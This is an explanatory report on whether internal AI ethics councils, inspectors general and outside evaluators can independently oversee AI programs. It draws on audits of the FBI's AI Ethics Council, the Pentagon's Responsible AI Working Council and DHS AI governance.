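# Can AI ethics bodies oversee programs their own members run?

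## Three kinds of oversight body and four questions to ask of each

An AI ethics body is a committee, office or panel that judges whether an organization builds or uses artificial intelligence (AI) lawfully, safely and fairly. Some of these bodies draw their members from the same staff who build, buy or run the AI. The US Department of Defense has a clear example. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) that the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer has principal responsibility for developing and deploying AI, including overseeing whether the department uses it responsibly. The department's directive *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), which serves as the office's charter, requires the same official to speed up the adoption of AI and lead the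 policy for applying the department's AI ethics principles. This officer therefore has to explain why a project is late and is also supposed to notice and object if it is unsafe.

The conflict here is self-review, in which people judge work that they did, manage or will get credit for. It can cause trouble even when everyone acts in good faith, because someone whose career depends on delivering a system will tend to interpret ambiguous evidence about it favorably.

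### The kinds of body

Large organizations check their own use of AI through three kinds of body. An internal council is a committee of staff that reviews the organization's AI projects, whether or not its members run such projects. An inspector general (IG) is an official inside a US government agency who can legally audit and investigate, and who reports to both the agency head and Congress. The third kind is external and is either an external review board, a group of outsiders who advise on or decide about an organization's conduct, or an outside evaluator, an independent firm or nonprofit that tests an AI developer's models or examines its safety claims.

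| Body | Who appoints it | Who pays | Whom it reports to | Advises or decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal council | Management | The organization, through members' ordinary salaries | Management, sometimes the board of directors | Usually advises; management can overrule it |
| Inspector general | At large agencies the president, with the Senate's consent; at many small ones the agency's leadership | Congress, through appropriations | The agency head and Congress | Recommends; cannot order changes to a program |
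| External review board | Usually the company, at least at the start | The company, directly or through a trust | Management, the board of directors or the public | Usually advises; a contract can give it power to decide |
| Outside evaluator | The developer invites it | The developer, or the evaluator's own donors | The developer, and the public as far as their agreement allows | Advises |

These are typical arrangements, and individual bodies vary. The last column depends heavily on legal form. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) point out in *How to design an AI ethics board* that a company can bind itself to an outside board's rulings by signing a contract with the board. They think it is very difficult, and perhaps impossible, to give a committee of employees binding power, and senior management can dissolve such a committee at any time. The only ethics board with binding power they knew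 of when they wrote was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what may stay up on Facebook and Instagram.

### Threats to independence

Auditors have dealt with self-review for much longer than AI reviewers have, and they have catalogued the ways a reviewer's judgment can go wrong. GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known as the Yellow Book, sets the rules for audits of US government programs. This current edition covers performance audits that begin on or after 15 December 2025. The major changes GAO announced concern quality management, and the rules on independence carry over from the previous edition. GAO names seven threats in those rules. The AI examples here are illustrations.

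- Self-interest: money or another personal stake sways the reviewer. A council member whose bonus depends on launching a chatbot votes on whether to launch it.
- Self-review: the reviewer has to judge the results of their own earlier work. The engineer who designed the fairness test for a hiring model rules on whether the test was good enough.
- Bias: a political, ideological or other conviction gets in the way. A reviewer who thinks that any delay helps a rival power assesses a targeting tool.
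- Familiarity: the reviewer is too close to the people under review. She assesses the work of a team leader who has been her colleague for ten years.
- Undue influence: somebody outside the review body applies pressure. A vice president allows three days to examine a model because he has already announced the launch date.
- Management participation: the reviewer does management's job. A council member writes the rollout plan for an AI system and then votes on the plan.
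- Structural: the problem is the review body's place in the organization. The review team works for the executive whose AI products it reviews.

GAO's self-review threat concerns auditors who earlier did other work for the client. The conflict at the Pentagon is broader because it combines the self-review, self-interest and management participation threats, and often the structural threat too. GAO tells auditors to weigh threats together as well as one by one. The test is whether a reasonable and informed third party would conclude that the auditor is independent. Auditors therefore need to be independent in both mind and appearance, and even an honest reviewer can fail on appearance alone.

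GAO's examples nearly describe a council of program managers. One is an auditor who sits as a voting member of the audited organization's management committee. Another is an audit team member who recently held a job there that carried significant influence over the matter under audit.

Some of these threats come from a particular person, and removing that person removes the threat. GAO suggests taking a conflicted auditor off the team or having an auditor from outside the team review the work. Councils have an equivalent in recusal, where a member withdraws from a decision in which they have an interest. Recusal helps when one member out of twelve has a stake, but much less when all twelve run AI programs and take turns judging one another's, because the remaining members know that their own projects will be reviewed soon.

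For structural threats, GAO looks instead to protections in constitutions and statutes. These stop the audited organization from abolishing the audit office, interfering with the scope or timing of its work, or changing its findings. They also require the agency head to tell the legislature if the head of the audit office is removed, and why. An ethics council that a company or agency sets up by memo has none of these protections.

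The Yellow Book's standards are a good guide to how much weight an outsider should put on an ethics council's approval, although they don't apply to these councils and most councils never claimed to perform audits. Auditors distinguish advice from assurance, which is a statement meant to raise other people's confidence that an organization has its risks under control. A council of insiders can give excellent advice, but its approval is poor assurance.

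### The three lines

Corporate risk managers build the same distinction into the organization chart with the three lines model, which is maintained by a professional body, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). The first line is the people who deliver the organization's products and services and own the risks of that work. The second line is specialists in areas such as compliance, security and quality, who support, monitor and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether controls work and reports to the board of directors instead of to the managers it checks. The board hires and fires the head of internal audit and meets that person without management present. Internal auditors can consult any person or record they need, and they decline to give assurance on an activity that they run or recently ran.

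Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, applied the three lines model to AI companies. He put research leads, product managers and the executives above them in the first line, so the people who train an AI model are also the first responsible for its risks.

An ethics council usually belongs with the specialists in the second line, whose concerns include what the IIA calls "acceptable ethical behavior". The IIA says second-line roles are part of management's responsibilities and "never fully independent from management", whoever they report to. A council whose members also run AI programs belongs to both the first and second lines. The IIA allows organizations to blend those roles, but a blended council is even closer to the work it oversees than a separate one. An inspector general is closer to internal audit but also reports to Congress. Outside evaluators fall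 beyond all three lines, among what the IIA calls external assurance providers.

The IIA issued a new statement of the model in July 2026, and Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reports that it keeps the core structure. In practice, roughly 32% of internal audit leaders have at least some second-line duties, according to the IIA's *New research highlights increased synergy between internal audit and risk management*, so they do some of management's work even though their job is to be independent of it. The IIA's *Statements of Position* call for safeguards in such cases.

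In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of respondents said that their organization followed the model. Schuett looked for good studies of whether it reduces risk and found none. He did find some evidence for internal audit alone, including a survey at 37 multinational companies in Germany in which managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. That sample is small, and the survey measured only what managers believed. Schuett also cites critics whose two complaints apply directly to ethics councils. Specialists who work closely with people seeking profit can pick up their appetite for risk, and they may not realize that they see only what the operating staff choose to show them.

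### The case for insiders

Insiders have several advantages, and the strongest is knowledge. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an accountability framework for federal agencies, warns that AI is hard to oversee because its inputs and operations are not always visible. The people who chose the training data know what is in it, which test the team skipped and which colleague had doubts. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier argue that company employees get information more easily because they have better networks and a better feel for how the place works, while an outside board may need a long time to reach the same understanding. Insiders may also have the technical skill to argue with the builders, which specialists in the second line often lack.

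An insider can also hear about a project early, while it is still being planned and dropping a data source or adding a human check takes an afternoon. After the organization has signed contracts and trained its staff on the system, the same change may take months. Outside boards tend to get involved late and meet rarely. The ethics board at Axon, a company that sells equipment to police forces, held two official meetings a year.

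However, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier argue that employees find it much harder to play an adversarial role when safety conflicts with profit, and that they have less protection if management takes offense. They also worry that any ethics board that helps assess risks may lead other teams to rely on it and check their own work less carefully, which does harm if the board has time only for a quick look.

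I would separate two situations that the arguments tend to run together.

Insiders are probably the best reviewers available when a team has overlooked something and would be glad to know. When the leadership wants a project and an honest finding would stop it, the reviewers' knowledge matters less than what happens to them if they report it. Insider review therefore looks weakest on the decisions that most need a check.

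The main question is whether a reviewer must run the programs to understand them. Inspectors general and internal auditors also work inside the organization and have a right to its records, but they do not manage what they examine. Defenders of councils can answer that a right to records is a poor substitute for having built the system, since an auditor has to know which records to ask for. The track record of actual oversight bodies can help settle how far that holds for AI.

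### Four questions

Is the body independent? A body is independent if the party it reviews does not control its appointments, pay, budget, agenda or survival. Much of the evidence is in charters, budgets, contracts and the rules for removing members. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier favor boards that choose their own future members, and they want no one to be able to remove a member over a substantive decision. The rest of the evidence is whether anyone has cut the body's budget, replaced its members or closed it after an unwelcome finding.

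What can the body see? Information access covers both what a body has a right to see and what people actually show it, and these can differ widely. Useful evidence includes refusals, redactions and, above all, the dates when the body learned of each project, because a body that learns of a project after the decision can't influence it. A reviewer who works from a list of AI uses will also miss whatever an office left off it. US agencies review and list their AI by use case, meaning one specific purpose for which an agency uses an AI system. Pentagon officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 use cases as of February 2026.

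Can the body be captured? An overseer is captured when it comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. This can happen to a body with an excellent charter, because capture works through careers, friendships and fees over a period of years. GAO's examples of threats suggest what to look for: dependence on one client's money, job negotiations with the organization under audit, and long association between reviewer and reviewed. Findings are harder to interpret, because a council that has approved every project may be captured, or it may have fixed the bad ones early, as its defenders would predict. Drafts can help show which happened, since they record what changed in a project between submission and approval.

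The question of follow-through is whether anyone acts on a body's findings and recommendations, and who checks that they did. The best evidence is a public, dated list of recommendations on which someone other than the reviewed office decides when to close an item. Binding power helps less than one might expect. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier note that a company that defies a binding ruling faces, at worst, liability for breach of contract, and that boards without such power can still publish their views or resign in protest. Even GAO, which is in a different branch of government from the agencies it audits, cannot make them comply. In its October 2026 report, it recommended that Congress consider directing the Pentagon to carry out AI recommendations that GAO had already made.

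## Internal councils at the FBI and the Pentagon

The FBI and the Pentagon each set up an internal AI council in 2021, and government auditors have since looked at both. The FBI's council votes on whether a project may go ahead. The Pentagon's council is a forum where officials from across the department share practices and try to solve common problems, while the military services and agencies run the projects themselves. Both councils stopped their normal work for months, for reasons that had little to do with the safety of any particular AI system.

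### How the FBI council reviews a project

The most detailed public description of the FBI's AI Ethics Council is in *Audit of the DEA’s and FBI’s Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the Office of the Inspector General at the Department of Justice (DOJ), the FBI's parent department. The bureau created the council in November 2021 with a chairperson, voting members, non-voting advisers and a coordinator. Members judge projects against a 2020 executive order on federal use of AI. They also apply ethics principles that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, issued the same year. Under these broad principles, agencies should respect the law, stay objective and keep AI systems secure, among other things.

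The review has five steps:

1. The project team must go to the council once its use case moves beyond research and development and into planning.
2. The team fills in an intake form, which covers the purpose of the use case, its expected benefits and possible risks, privacy, and plans for monitoring the system over time.
3. Council members meet the team to discuss the ethical issues.
4. The council votes, and a majority decides whether the use case meets the ethical requirements.
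5. After a yes vote, the council writes down the key points behind its decision, and the FBI's Office of the Chief Information Officer tracks the use case in the bureau's AI inventory. A team that can't show that it meets the requirements has to revise its compliance plan or retire the use case.

Formally, this council is stronger than the typical internal council, which only advises. A no vote has consequences, and the council reviews projects at the planning stage, when changes are still easy to make. However, it depends heavily on what the team tells it. The team writes the form, and the auditors describe no testing by the council and no follow-up after approval. They also mention no limit on how often a team can submit a revised plan, so a refusal may work more like a request for changes. That isn't necessarily a flaw, since fixing projects is part of a council's job, but it means outsiders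 can't easily judge how firm the council is.

### Who votes

The public record does not show whether people who run AI programs vote on the FBI's council. The auditors list the roles on the council but not the offices the members come from. DOJ's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024), which describes how the department governs AI, mentions the council only in passing.

How much weight the FBI council's approvals deserve depends partly on who votes. The council has non-voting advisers, and project staff would suit that role because they could explain a system to the voting members without judging it. The FBI may use the role this way, but the voting members could also come from the offices that build, buy and promote the bureau's AI. At the time of the audit, the head of the FBI's Science and Technology Branch was also its Chief AI Officer, so one senior official was already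 responsible for both technology and AI governance.

The record is clearer for the Justice Department as a whole. Its plan lists the members of the Emerging Technology Board, which governed AI across the department. They included the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Bureau of Prisons and the US Marshals Service, as well as the Civil Rights Division and the Office of Privacy and Civil Liberties. Members represented their own parts of the department and voted, so users of AI helped govern it at this level, alongside offices responsible for raising civil rights and privacy concerns.

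The board's votes were not final, because the department's Chief AI Officer could suspend a use case that lacked the required safeguards, or end it if it was already running. DOJ specified that councils like the FBI's inform department-wide governance but do not replace it. The FBI's council was therefore the first check on a project, and the department could overrule it. How well this worked depended on the Chief AI Officer, whose duties included both promoting AI and managing its risks.

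### What the inspector general found

Congress ordered the audit in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2023, which directed the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and their inspectors general to look for barriers that slowed them down. The auditors interviewed DOJ's Chief AI Officer and staff from five parts of the FBI, including its technology, legal and intelligence offices. They also read policies and the bureau's answers to earlier requests for information.

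Inspectors general have a legal right to an agency's records, but these auditors made little use of it when reviewing the council. They say they did not review its process comprehensively, and they do not report re-examining any approved project. The FBI published its main AI policy in October 2024, too late for them to evaluate it fully. The audit is therefore good evidence of the council's speed but weak evidence of the quality of its decisions.

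From January 2022 through July 2024, the council approved 20 use cases, taking an average of 40 days from submission. Another 17 were still waiting in July 2024, after an average of 173 days and a maximum of 302. The council approved one use case in the first seven months of 2024.

The main reason was that the FBI had paused council reviews in 2024, except for urgent cases, because new rules were arriving, FBI staff told the auditors. One was memo M-24-10 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The FBI also expected a presidential memorandum on AI in national security, which came out that October. The FBI planned to restart reviews in January 2025.

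The 40-day average covers only finished reviews, and easy cases tend to finish first. The 173-day average covers cases that were still waiting, so the final figure for those cases must be higher. The pause does not explain the whole delay. A use case that had waited 302 days by July 2024 must have reached the council by early October 2023. It had waited about three months before 2024 began, more than twice the average for approved cases.

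The FBI had a reasonable argument for pausing, since a project that passed under the old rules might have needed a second review under the new ones. But the intelligence community's ethics principles still applied, and the council could have kept using them. It is unclear from the audit whether any team began using its system while waiting.

The auditors treated the queue mainly as a problem for AI adoption. They listed hiring, procurement, old computer systems and the changing policy landscape as barriers, and under the last they included a possible backlog at the ethics council. FBI staff hadn't named this as a barrier; the auditors added it themselves. Because Congress had asked them to look for things that slow AI down, they were almost certain to count careful review as an obstacle. Congress did not ask them whether the council had caught a bad project.

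The auditors made three recommendations to the FBI: finish an assessment of where it needs AI, give certain officials more flexible authority to fund research and prototypes, and send Congress an overdue report on AI adoption. None concerned the council's membership, speed or standards. The auditors also reported no refusals, so the public can't tell whether the council turned no one down, persuaded weak teams to withdraw or left the hard cases in the queue.

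### AI that the council never sees

FBI staff told the auditors that vendors may build AI into ordinary software without telling the buyer. The bureau can be certain whether software contains AI only if the vendor supplies a list of the software's components, called a software bill of materials, and few vendors do. FBI employees could therefore be using AI without knowing it, and no one would have sent it to the council.

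The best argument for insiders, their knowledge of the system, is weaker when an agency buys the system as a finished product. The staff member who bought it often can't explain its training data, and DOJ acknowledged in its compliance plan that most of its AI systems were commercial products whose code, models and data it generally could not examine. An insider may know little more about these systems than an outsider.

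The FBI was also still taking inventory of its AI systems when the audit ended. In March 2024 it asked its offices which systems used computer vision, in August it asked about all other AI, and in November it began asking system owners for details. An annual inventory can find systems that were never brought to the council, but it too relies on the people who run them to recognize AI and report it.

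The council originally exempted AI on national security systems, which handle intelligence work and classified information. The FBI dropped this exemption in anticipation of the presidential memorandum. Its policy now requires every AI use case to go to the council, which will have lengthened the council's queue.

### The budget office rule

The rules changed again soon after the council was due to restart. On 3 April 2025, OMB director Russell Vought replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The new memo directs agencies to remove barriers to AI but keeps a set of safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

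Before an agency uses high-impact AI, it must test the system and write an impact assessment, which covers the system's purpose, data quality and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. An agency that can't see inside a vendor's product must test it another way, for example by sending it queries and studying the answers. Agencies had 365 days to document these safeguards, which put the deadline in early April 2026. If a use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI.

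Vought also requires each agency's Chief AI Officer to set up an independent review of high-impact use cases before an official formally accepts the remaining risks and lets the work go ahead. The reviewers are independent of the project but still answer to the same agency. This would still be an improvement on a council of program managers who judge one another's programs.

Other parts of the memo favor the opposite approach. Agencies should delegate assessing and accepting risk to trained officials at the lowest appropriate level, and Vought encourages them to choose people who are accountable for the use case's mission outcome. This is sensible in that whoever gains from a system should also answer for its failures, much as the first line owns its risks in the three lines model. But the person who most wants the system to work then decides whether it is safe enough, so the arrangement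 depends heavily on the independent review.

The Chief AI Officer has a similar conflict. Vought expects this person to champion the agency's AI goals, oversee compliance with the safeguards, and serve as vice-chair of the agency's AI governance board. The officer can also waive a safeguard that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, but must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year, and publish a summary where the law allows. Vought requires the governance boards of large agencies to include legal, privacy and civil rights officials and, when relevant, the officials who implement AI in program offices.

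The memo also has two large exemptions. Its safeguards for high-impact AI do not apply to members of the intelligence community, and none of it covers AI that is part of a national security system. The first exemption may apply to the FBI, whose officials told the inspector general's auditors that the entire bureau belongs to the intelligence community. But DOJ has listed some FBI systems as high-impact, so it appears to consider the bureau subject to the safeguards, at least for law enforcement.

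### The FBI's record in 2026

DOJ's 2025 AI inventory, published in January 2026, listed 50 FBI use cases, up from 19 a year earlier, according to FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* (2026). The FBI had classed nine of them as high-impact. All nine were already in use in law enforcement, but none had completed the required risk management steps. Vendors had built eight of the nine.

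The nine systems do the kind of work the safeguards exist for. Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn’t keeping up* describes them as tools for biometric identification, facial recognition and automated analysis, which can narrow a list of suspects or decide which leads come first. FBI policy treats a facial recognition match as only a lead, not probable cause. That limits the damage from a false match, but a wrong lead can still send investigators to an innocent person.

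The FBI was not yet in breach in January, because agencies could keep running high-impact systems until the deadline. In August, FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reported that DOJ had missed the deadline and still had not posted an updated inventory. The FBI may have finished some of the work privately since January. If it did not, and no waiver applied, the memo required it to stop using those systems. There is no public sign that it has stopped.

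The same article reported that the FBI's Chief AI Officer, Katie Noyes, had told a conference that the bureau had 139 approved use cases, nearly three times the January figure. The FBI said that newer approvals would appear in the next annual inventory. DOJ also merged widely used tools into department-wide entries, according to Biometric Update, and agencies don't have to list their intelligence uses publicly. The two numbers may therefore count somewhat different things, and the gap doesn't necessarily mean the FBI concealed anything. Still, outsiders work from a list that can be most of a year old while the FBI's use of AI is growing very quickly.

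The council also seems to have sped up its reviews. If the 139 approvals include the 20 it had granted by July 2024, the FBI approved about 119 more in the following two years. Most of these presumably came after January 2025, when reviews were due to restart, at a rate of around six a month. Before the pause, the council had averaged less than one a month. It may have gained staff, grouped similar projects, cleared simple cases quickly or reviewed projects less closely. The FBI has not published anything that would show why.

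Noyes, the official in charge of the FBI's AI, said that an "AI review board" looks at every use case and runs tests under a range of conditions. It is unclear whether this is the Ethics Council under a new name, the governance board that the FBI's 2024 policy called for, or something else. If the board does run tests, it fills a gap in the process that the auditors described. Noyes also said that the FBI now breaks risk down by application, takes a little more risk where it has more trust, and sends some projects "back to the drawing board".

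In January, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that DOJ had failed for the second year running to report how it was implementing its risk safeguards. The three facial recognition entries in the inventory had 2025 deployment dates, although according to earlier reports the FBI had been using the technology for years. If some of these tools are older than the council, the FBI may have started using them without the council's approval.

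The council's approval evidently did not guarantee that a system met the budget office's requirements. Under FBI policy, all AI goes to the council, yet nine of the bureau's most sensitive systems were running before those requirements had been met. Either the council approved them anyway, perhaps on the understanding that the work would be finished later, or the FBI was using them without its approval.

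### The Pentagon's Responsible AI Working Council

The Pentagon divides the work differently. A plan it published in 2022 assigned the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) to write guidance on responsible AI, and the military services and defense agencies to carry it out. The Responsible AI Working Council connects the CDAO with the services and agencies. The council has been the department's permanent working-level group on responsible AI since May 2021, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the audit that GAO published on 14 October 2026.

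The office behind the council has mixed aims. CDAO officials told GAO that their Responsible AI Division existed to speed up AI adoption by building trust through rigorous testing and monitoring, while also streamlining policy and regulatory barriers. The reasoning is that soldiers will use a system sooner if they trust it. This works as long as careful testing supports fast adoption, but it gives little guidance when a test shows that a system should be delayed.

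The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) also cites a government-wide project on managing AI risk. The staff let coordination lapse while they did other responsible AI work.

Officials from four components told GAO that during the gap they ran into problems that "would have benefited from collaboration". The Joint Staff, which supports the country's top military officers, had trouble coordinating its work on the 2022 plan. The Air Force was building its own AI governance system and struggled to find out what other components were doing. The council has met again since August 2025 but still has no charter that sets out its members' responsibilities or how often it should meet. GAO concluded that the council was "at risk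 of lapsing again".

Understaffing makes that risk more serious. In 2023, the Pentagon authorized ten positions for the Responsible AI Division, including an AI ethicist. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that only three were filled by February 2026. CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization that began in August 2025. Before the reorganization, the CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense, the department's second-highest official. It is now under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. This weakens its position to object and puts an office that oversees AI under a leader whose main responsibility is new technology.

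The 2022 plan contained 64 lines of effort, which are separate pieces of work such as writing guidance, training staff and building test tools. By April 2026, 29 of them were incomplete. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) compares this with the department's goals of finishing 56% by fiscal year 2024, 76% by 2025 and 84% by 2026. About 55% were complete in April 2026, just short of the 2024 target. To meet the 2026 target, the Pentagon would have had to finish 19 more in about five months, after finishing 35 in almost four years.

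Completing all 64 pieces of work would not show that the Pentagon's AI is safe. GAO found that the CDAO tracked how many were complete but had no measures of whether the Pentagon was adopting responsible AI practices. With that kind of tracking, an office could publish every guide on the list without knowing whether anyone had read them.

### What ten Pentagon projects revealed

To learn what happens inside individual projects, GAO also surveyed ten components: the five military services within the department, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Each answered questions about a single use case, such as automatic target recognition. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, almost entirely while the council was not meeting.

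| Question about the selected use case | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Has the component set up oversight bodies in its guidance, or started to? | 9 had |
| Has it taken steps to set up oversight activities in its guidance? | 7 had |
| Will someone continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 did not know |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | 6 yes, 4 no |
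| Do any of the project's requirements match the department's responsible AI tenets? | 4 said none did |

The components had made more progress in creating oversight bodies than in doing the work those bodies would oversee. Nine had at least begun to set one up, but four had identified no operational risks in the project they described. Some components faced practical obstacles. The Marine Corps reported that the department's responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, and the Air Force, like the FBI, could not learn enough about the data and algorithms behind vendors' proprietary models.

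GAO warns that ten cases can't represent the whole department. CDAO officials thought even the reported total of 378 use cases was probably too low. The answers also came from the components themselves, which might be expected to present their projects favorably, so the unfavorable answers are more believable than the favorable ones.

The survey also matters for the budget office's rule, which exempts national security systems. Vought justifies the exemption by saying that other policies govern these systems, and his first example is the Pentagon's 2022 plan. An AI targeting tool can therefore fall outside the federal safeguards because of a plan that the Pentagon has only partly carried out.

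GAO recommended that the CDAO write a charter for the council and deal with the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both in an email. GAO still lists them as open and will update their status only after it confirms what the department has done.

### How the two councils fail

FBI projects needed approval from the bureau's council, and when approvals stopped in 2024, projects piled up. Auditors could measure the backlog, and every team in it had a reason to complain. When the Pentagon council's meetings stopped, no project had to wait. Instead, officials who were trying to do responsible AI well could not find out what their colleagues had learned. They had much less power to get the meetings restarted than an impatient program manager would have had.

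A council with a vote annoys people, who are likely to push for faster approvals, and this may partly explain the FBI's 139. The danger is that the council keeps its formal power but gradually uses it less. A council without a vote can disappear without anyone deciding to abolish it, because it annoys nobody. A charter would help the Pentagon's council by making a missed meeting a breach of a written rule, although the FBI had a written procedure and still suspended it.

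Neither record shows that program staff voted through their own bad projects. The FBI has not said who votes, and GAO criticized the Pentagon's council for not meeting, rather than for approving something dangerous. The evidence for self-review is in the structure around the councils, where the same senior officials promote and oversee AI. Independent members alone would not have fixed the more mundane failures that auditors did document, because even an impartial council would have missed AI hidden in vendor software and would have stopped meeting if nobody had time to run it.

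Both councils depended on managers who could suspend the work without asking anyone outside. The public learned of both stoppages from audits that Congress had requested. Congress asked DOJ's inspector general what was slowing AI down, and the auditors found a backlog. GAO reviewed the Pentagon's oversight of responsible AI for a Senate committee and found unfilled posts and a council that had stopped meeting.

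## Inspectors general and their record on AI

Congress created the modern inspector general (IG) to address a conflict much like the one inside AI ethics councils. In the 1970s, congressional investigators found widespread mismanagement at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, whose audit and investigation units were weak. A House committee proposed putting those units under a single official with "no program operating responsibilities". Congress created the post in 1976, and in 1978 it passed the Inspector General Act, which set up 12 IGs and became the model for most later ones. There were 70 as of July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). The president appoints half of them and agency heads appoint the rest. Each leads an office of inspector general (OIG).

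### What an IG can and cannot do

An IG is entitled to "timely access to all records" about the programs she oversees, and under the U.S. Code only a law that expressly mentions the IG can narrow that right. She can subpoena documents, question people under oath and take complaints from employees while protecting their identities. The agency head may not stop her from starting or finishing an audit, except in some cases involving national security, which could matter for military AI.

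The Act also protects an IG's resources. IGs hire their own staff, and each larger agency's IG has a separate line in the federal budget, so the agency can't easily spend that money on something else. If the president asks Congress for less than an IG wanted, Congress sees both figures.

The IG's reports go to both the agency head and Congress, and most IGs must post audits online within three days of finishing them. Every six months the IG also lists earlier recommendations that the agency has not carried out. The agency head forwards this list to Congress and may add comments but not edit it. If the IG warns of a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, the agency head must pass the warning to Congress within seven days.

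The president can remove a presidentially appointed IG, but must first give both houses of Congress 30 days' written notice. Since 2022, the notice has had to include a "substantive rationale" for the removal.

An IG cannot order an agency to make changes. She can recommend that it switch off a faulty AI system and tell Congress if it refuses, but the agency makes the decision. This limit makes sense because an IG who ordered changes would soon be auditing the results of her own orders. The Congressional Research Service raises this concern about recent proposals for IGs to help design anti-fraud systems that they may later have to criticize.

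Most IGs also oversee only one agency. If the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) use the same vendor's facial recognition tool, no single IG can examine its use at both.

### Homeland Security's missing plan

The DHS inspector general published an audit of the department's AI governance in early 2025. The auditors credited DHS with appointing a chief AI officer and setting up working groups and a task force. But DHS had never written a plan to carry out its 2020 AI strategy, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025).

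Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* describes problems at two offices that are supposed to check the department's programs. The Privacy Office reviews whether programs comply with privacy law, but it had no formal process for choosing which programs to review or for making sure it completed the reviews. In 2024, an internal check found several incomplete reviews, some of them of generative AI tools. The Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties had drafted a framework for assessing AI risks but had not finalized it, and it had no formal process for ongoing oversight of AI.

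The auditors blamed a lack of resources. Neither office is responsible for building or promoting AI, so neither had the conflict of interest that affects councils of program managers, but both still did too little checking. Separating an ethics body from the programs it reviews doesn't help much if it has too few reviewers.

The auditors also found that DHS had no formal process for validating the information in its public AI reporting, and had limited evidence for its claim that its AI uses met federal requirements. They made 20 recommendations, and DHS agreed with all of them.

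It is unclear how many DHS has since carried out. The IG's six-monthly reports might show this, but they have been very late. The one for the half-year that ended in September 2025 took nine months to reach the public, about five months longer than the law allows, according to *Oversight diminished* (2026), an analysis by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce. The next one had still not appeared in mid-August 2026. Funding lapses at DHS explain part of the delay.

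### The Pentagon's overdue charter

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon IG office shares new details about its unfolding evaluation* (2024) reported that the Defense Department's inspector general chose to evaluate the Pentagon's AI office, which the CDAO leads, without waiting for a request from Congress.

DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's* (2024) covers the office's strategy and policy. The evaluators read policies and interviewed officials from four offices, and did not examine any AI system. They had also planned to examine how the office buys and develops AI products, but dropped that part after seeing how far behind the strategy and policy work was. They said they would consider a separate evaluation later.

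The inspectors found that the CDAO's office was powerful but had no approved charter. The deputy secretary of defense had ordered one by 1 June 2022, but two years later it was still a draft. The accompanying policy instruction and a plan for carrying out the department's 2023 AI strategy were also drafts. More than 60 official documents still assigned duties to the four organizations that had merged to form the office, and the new drafts would replace or cancel only six of them. The CDAO's staff and the department's chief information officer disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant, and so about which of them was responsible for it.

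The evaluators recommended that the CDAO publish the plan, sort out the old documents, and get the charter and instruction approved. The office neither agreed nor disagreed, arguing that it already had guidance for carrying out the strategy and didn't need a formally approved plan. It also asked the evaluators to blame the Pentagon's "organizationally siloed structure" instead, but they refused because they had no evidence for that.

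The office then handed over a finished plan before the report came out on 14 November 2024, so the IG closed the first recommendation at once. The charter, more than two years overdue, followed within days of publication. Federal News Network reported a few weeks later that the instruction was still in draft, which left the second recommendation open. David Edwards, who directs one of the IG's evaluation divisions, told the outlet that the IG's involvement had helped the department speed up. He had an interest in saying so, but the timing of the charter supports him.

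The IG's success here was narrow. The evaluators objected that the CDAO's responsibilities were unclear and warned that the Pentagon might miss out on the full benefits of AI, but they did not object to one official having both to speed up AI and to lead its ethics policy. The charter they helped get published includes both duties.

Edwards planned to go further in 2025, saying his office would look at Project Maven, which uses AI to help find targets in imagery, and Replicator, a program to field large numbers of cheap drones.

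### How long agencies take to act

The Pentagon's quick response was unusual. At the end of each fiscal year from 2020 to 2024, the department had between 1,400 and 1,638 open recommendations from its IG, and at one count their average age was 2.9 years. A recommendation is "resolved" once the agency has agreed to act or has proposed a fix, but the IG closes it only after checking that the agency has done what it agreed to do.

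In fiscal year 2024 the DoD OIG closed 521 recommendations:

| Time taken to close | Share of the 521 |
|---|---|
| Closed when the report came out | 6% |
| Up to 180 days | 11% |
| 181 to 364 days | 15% |
| 1 to 2 years | 28% |
| 3 years | 11% |
| 4 years or more | 28% |

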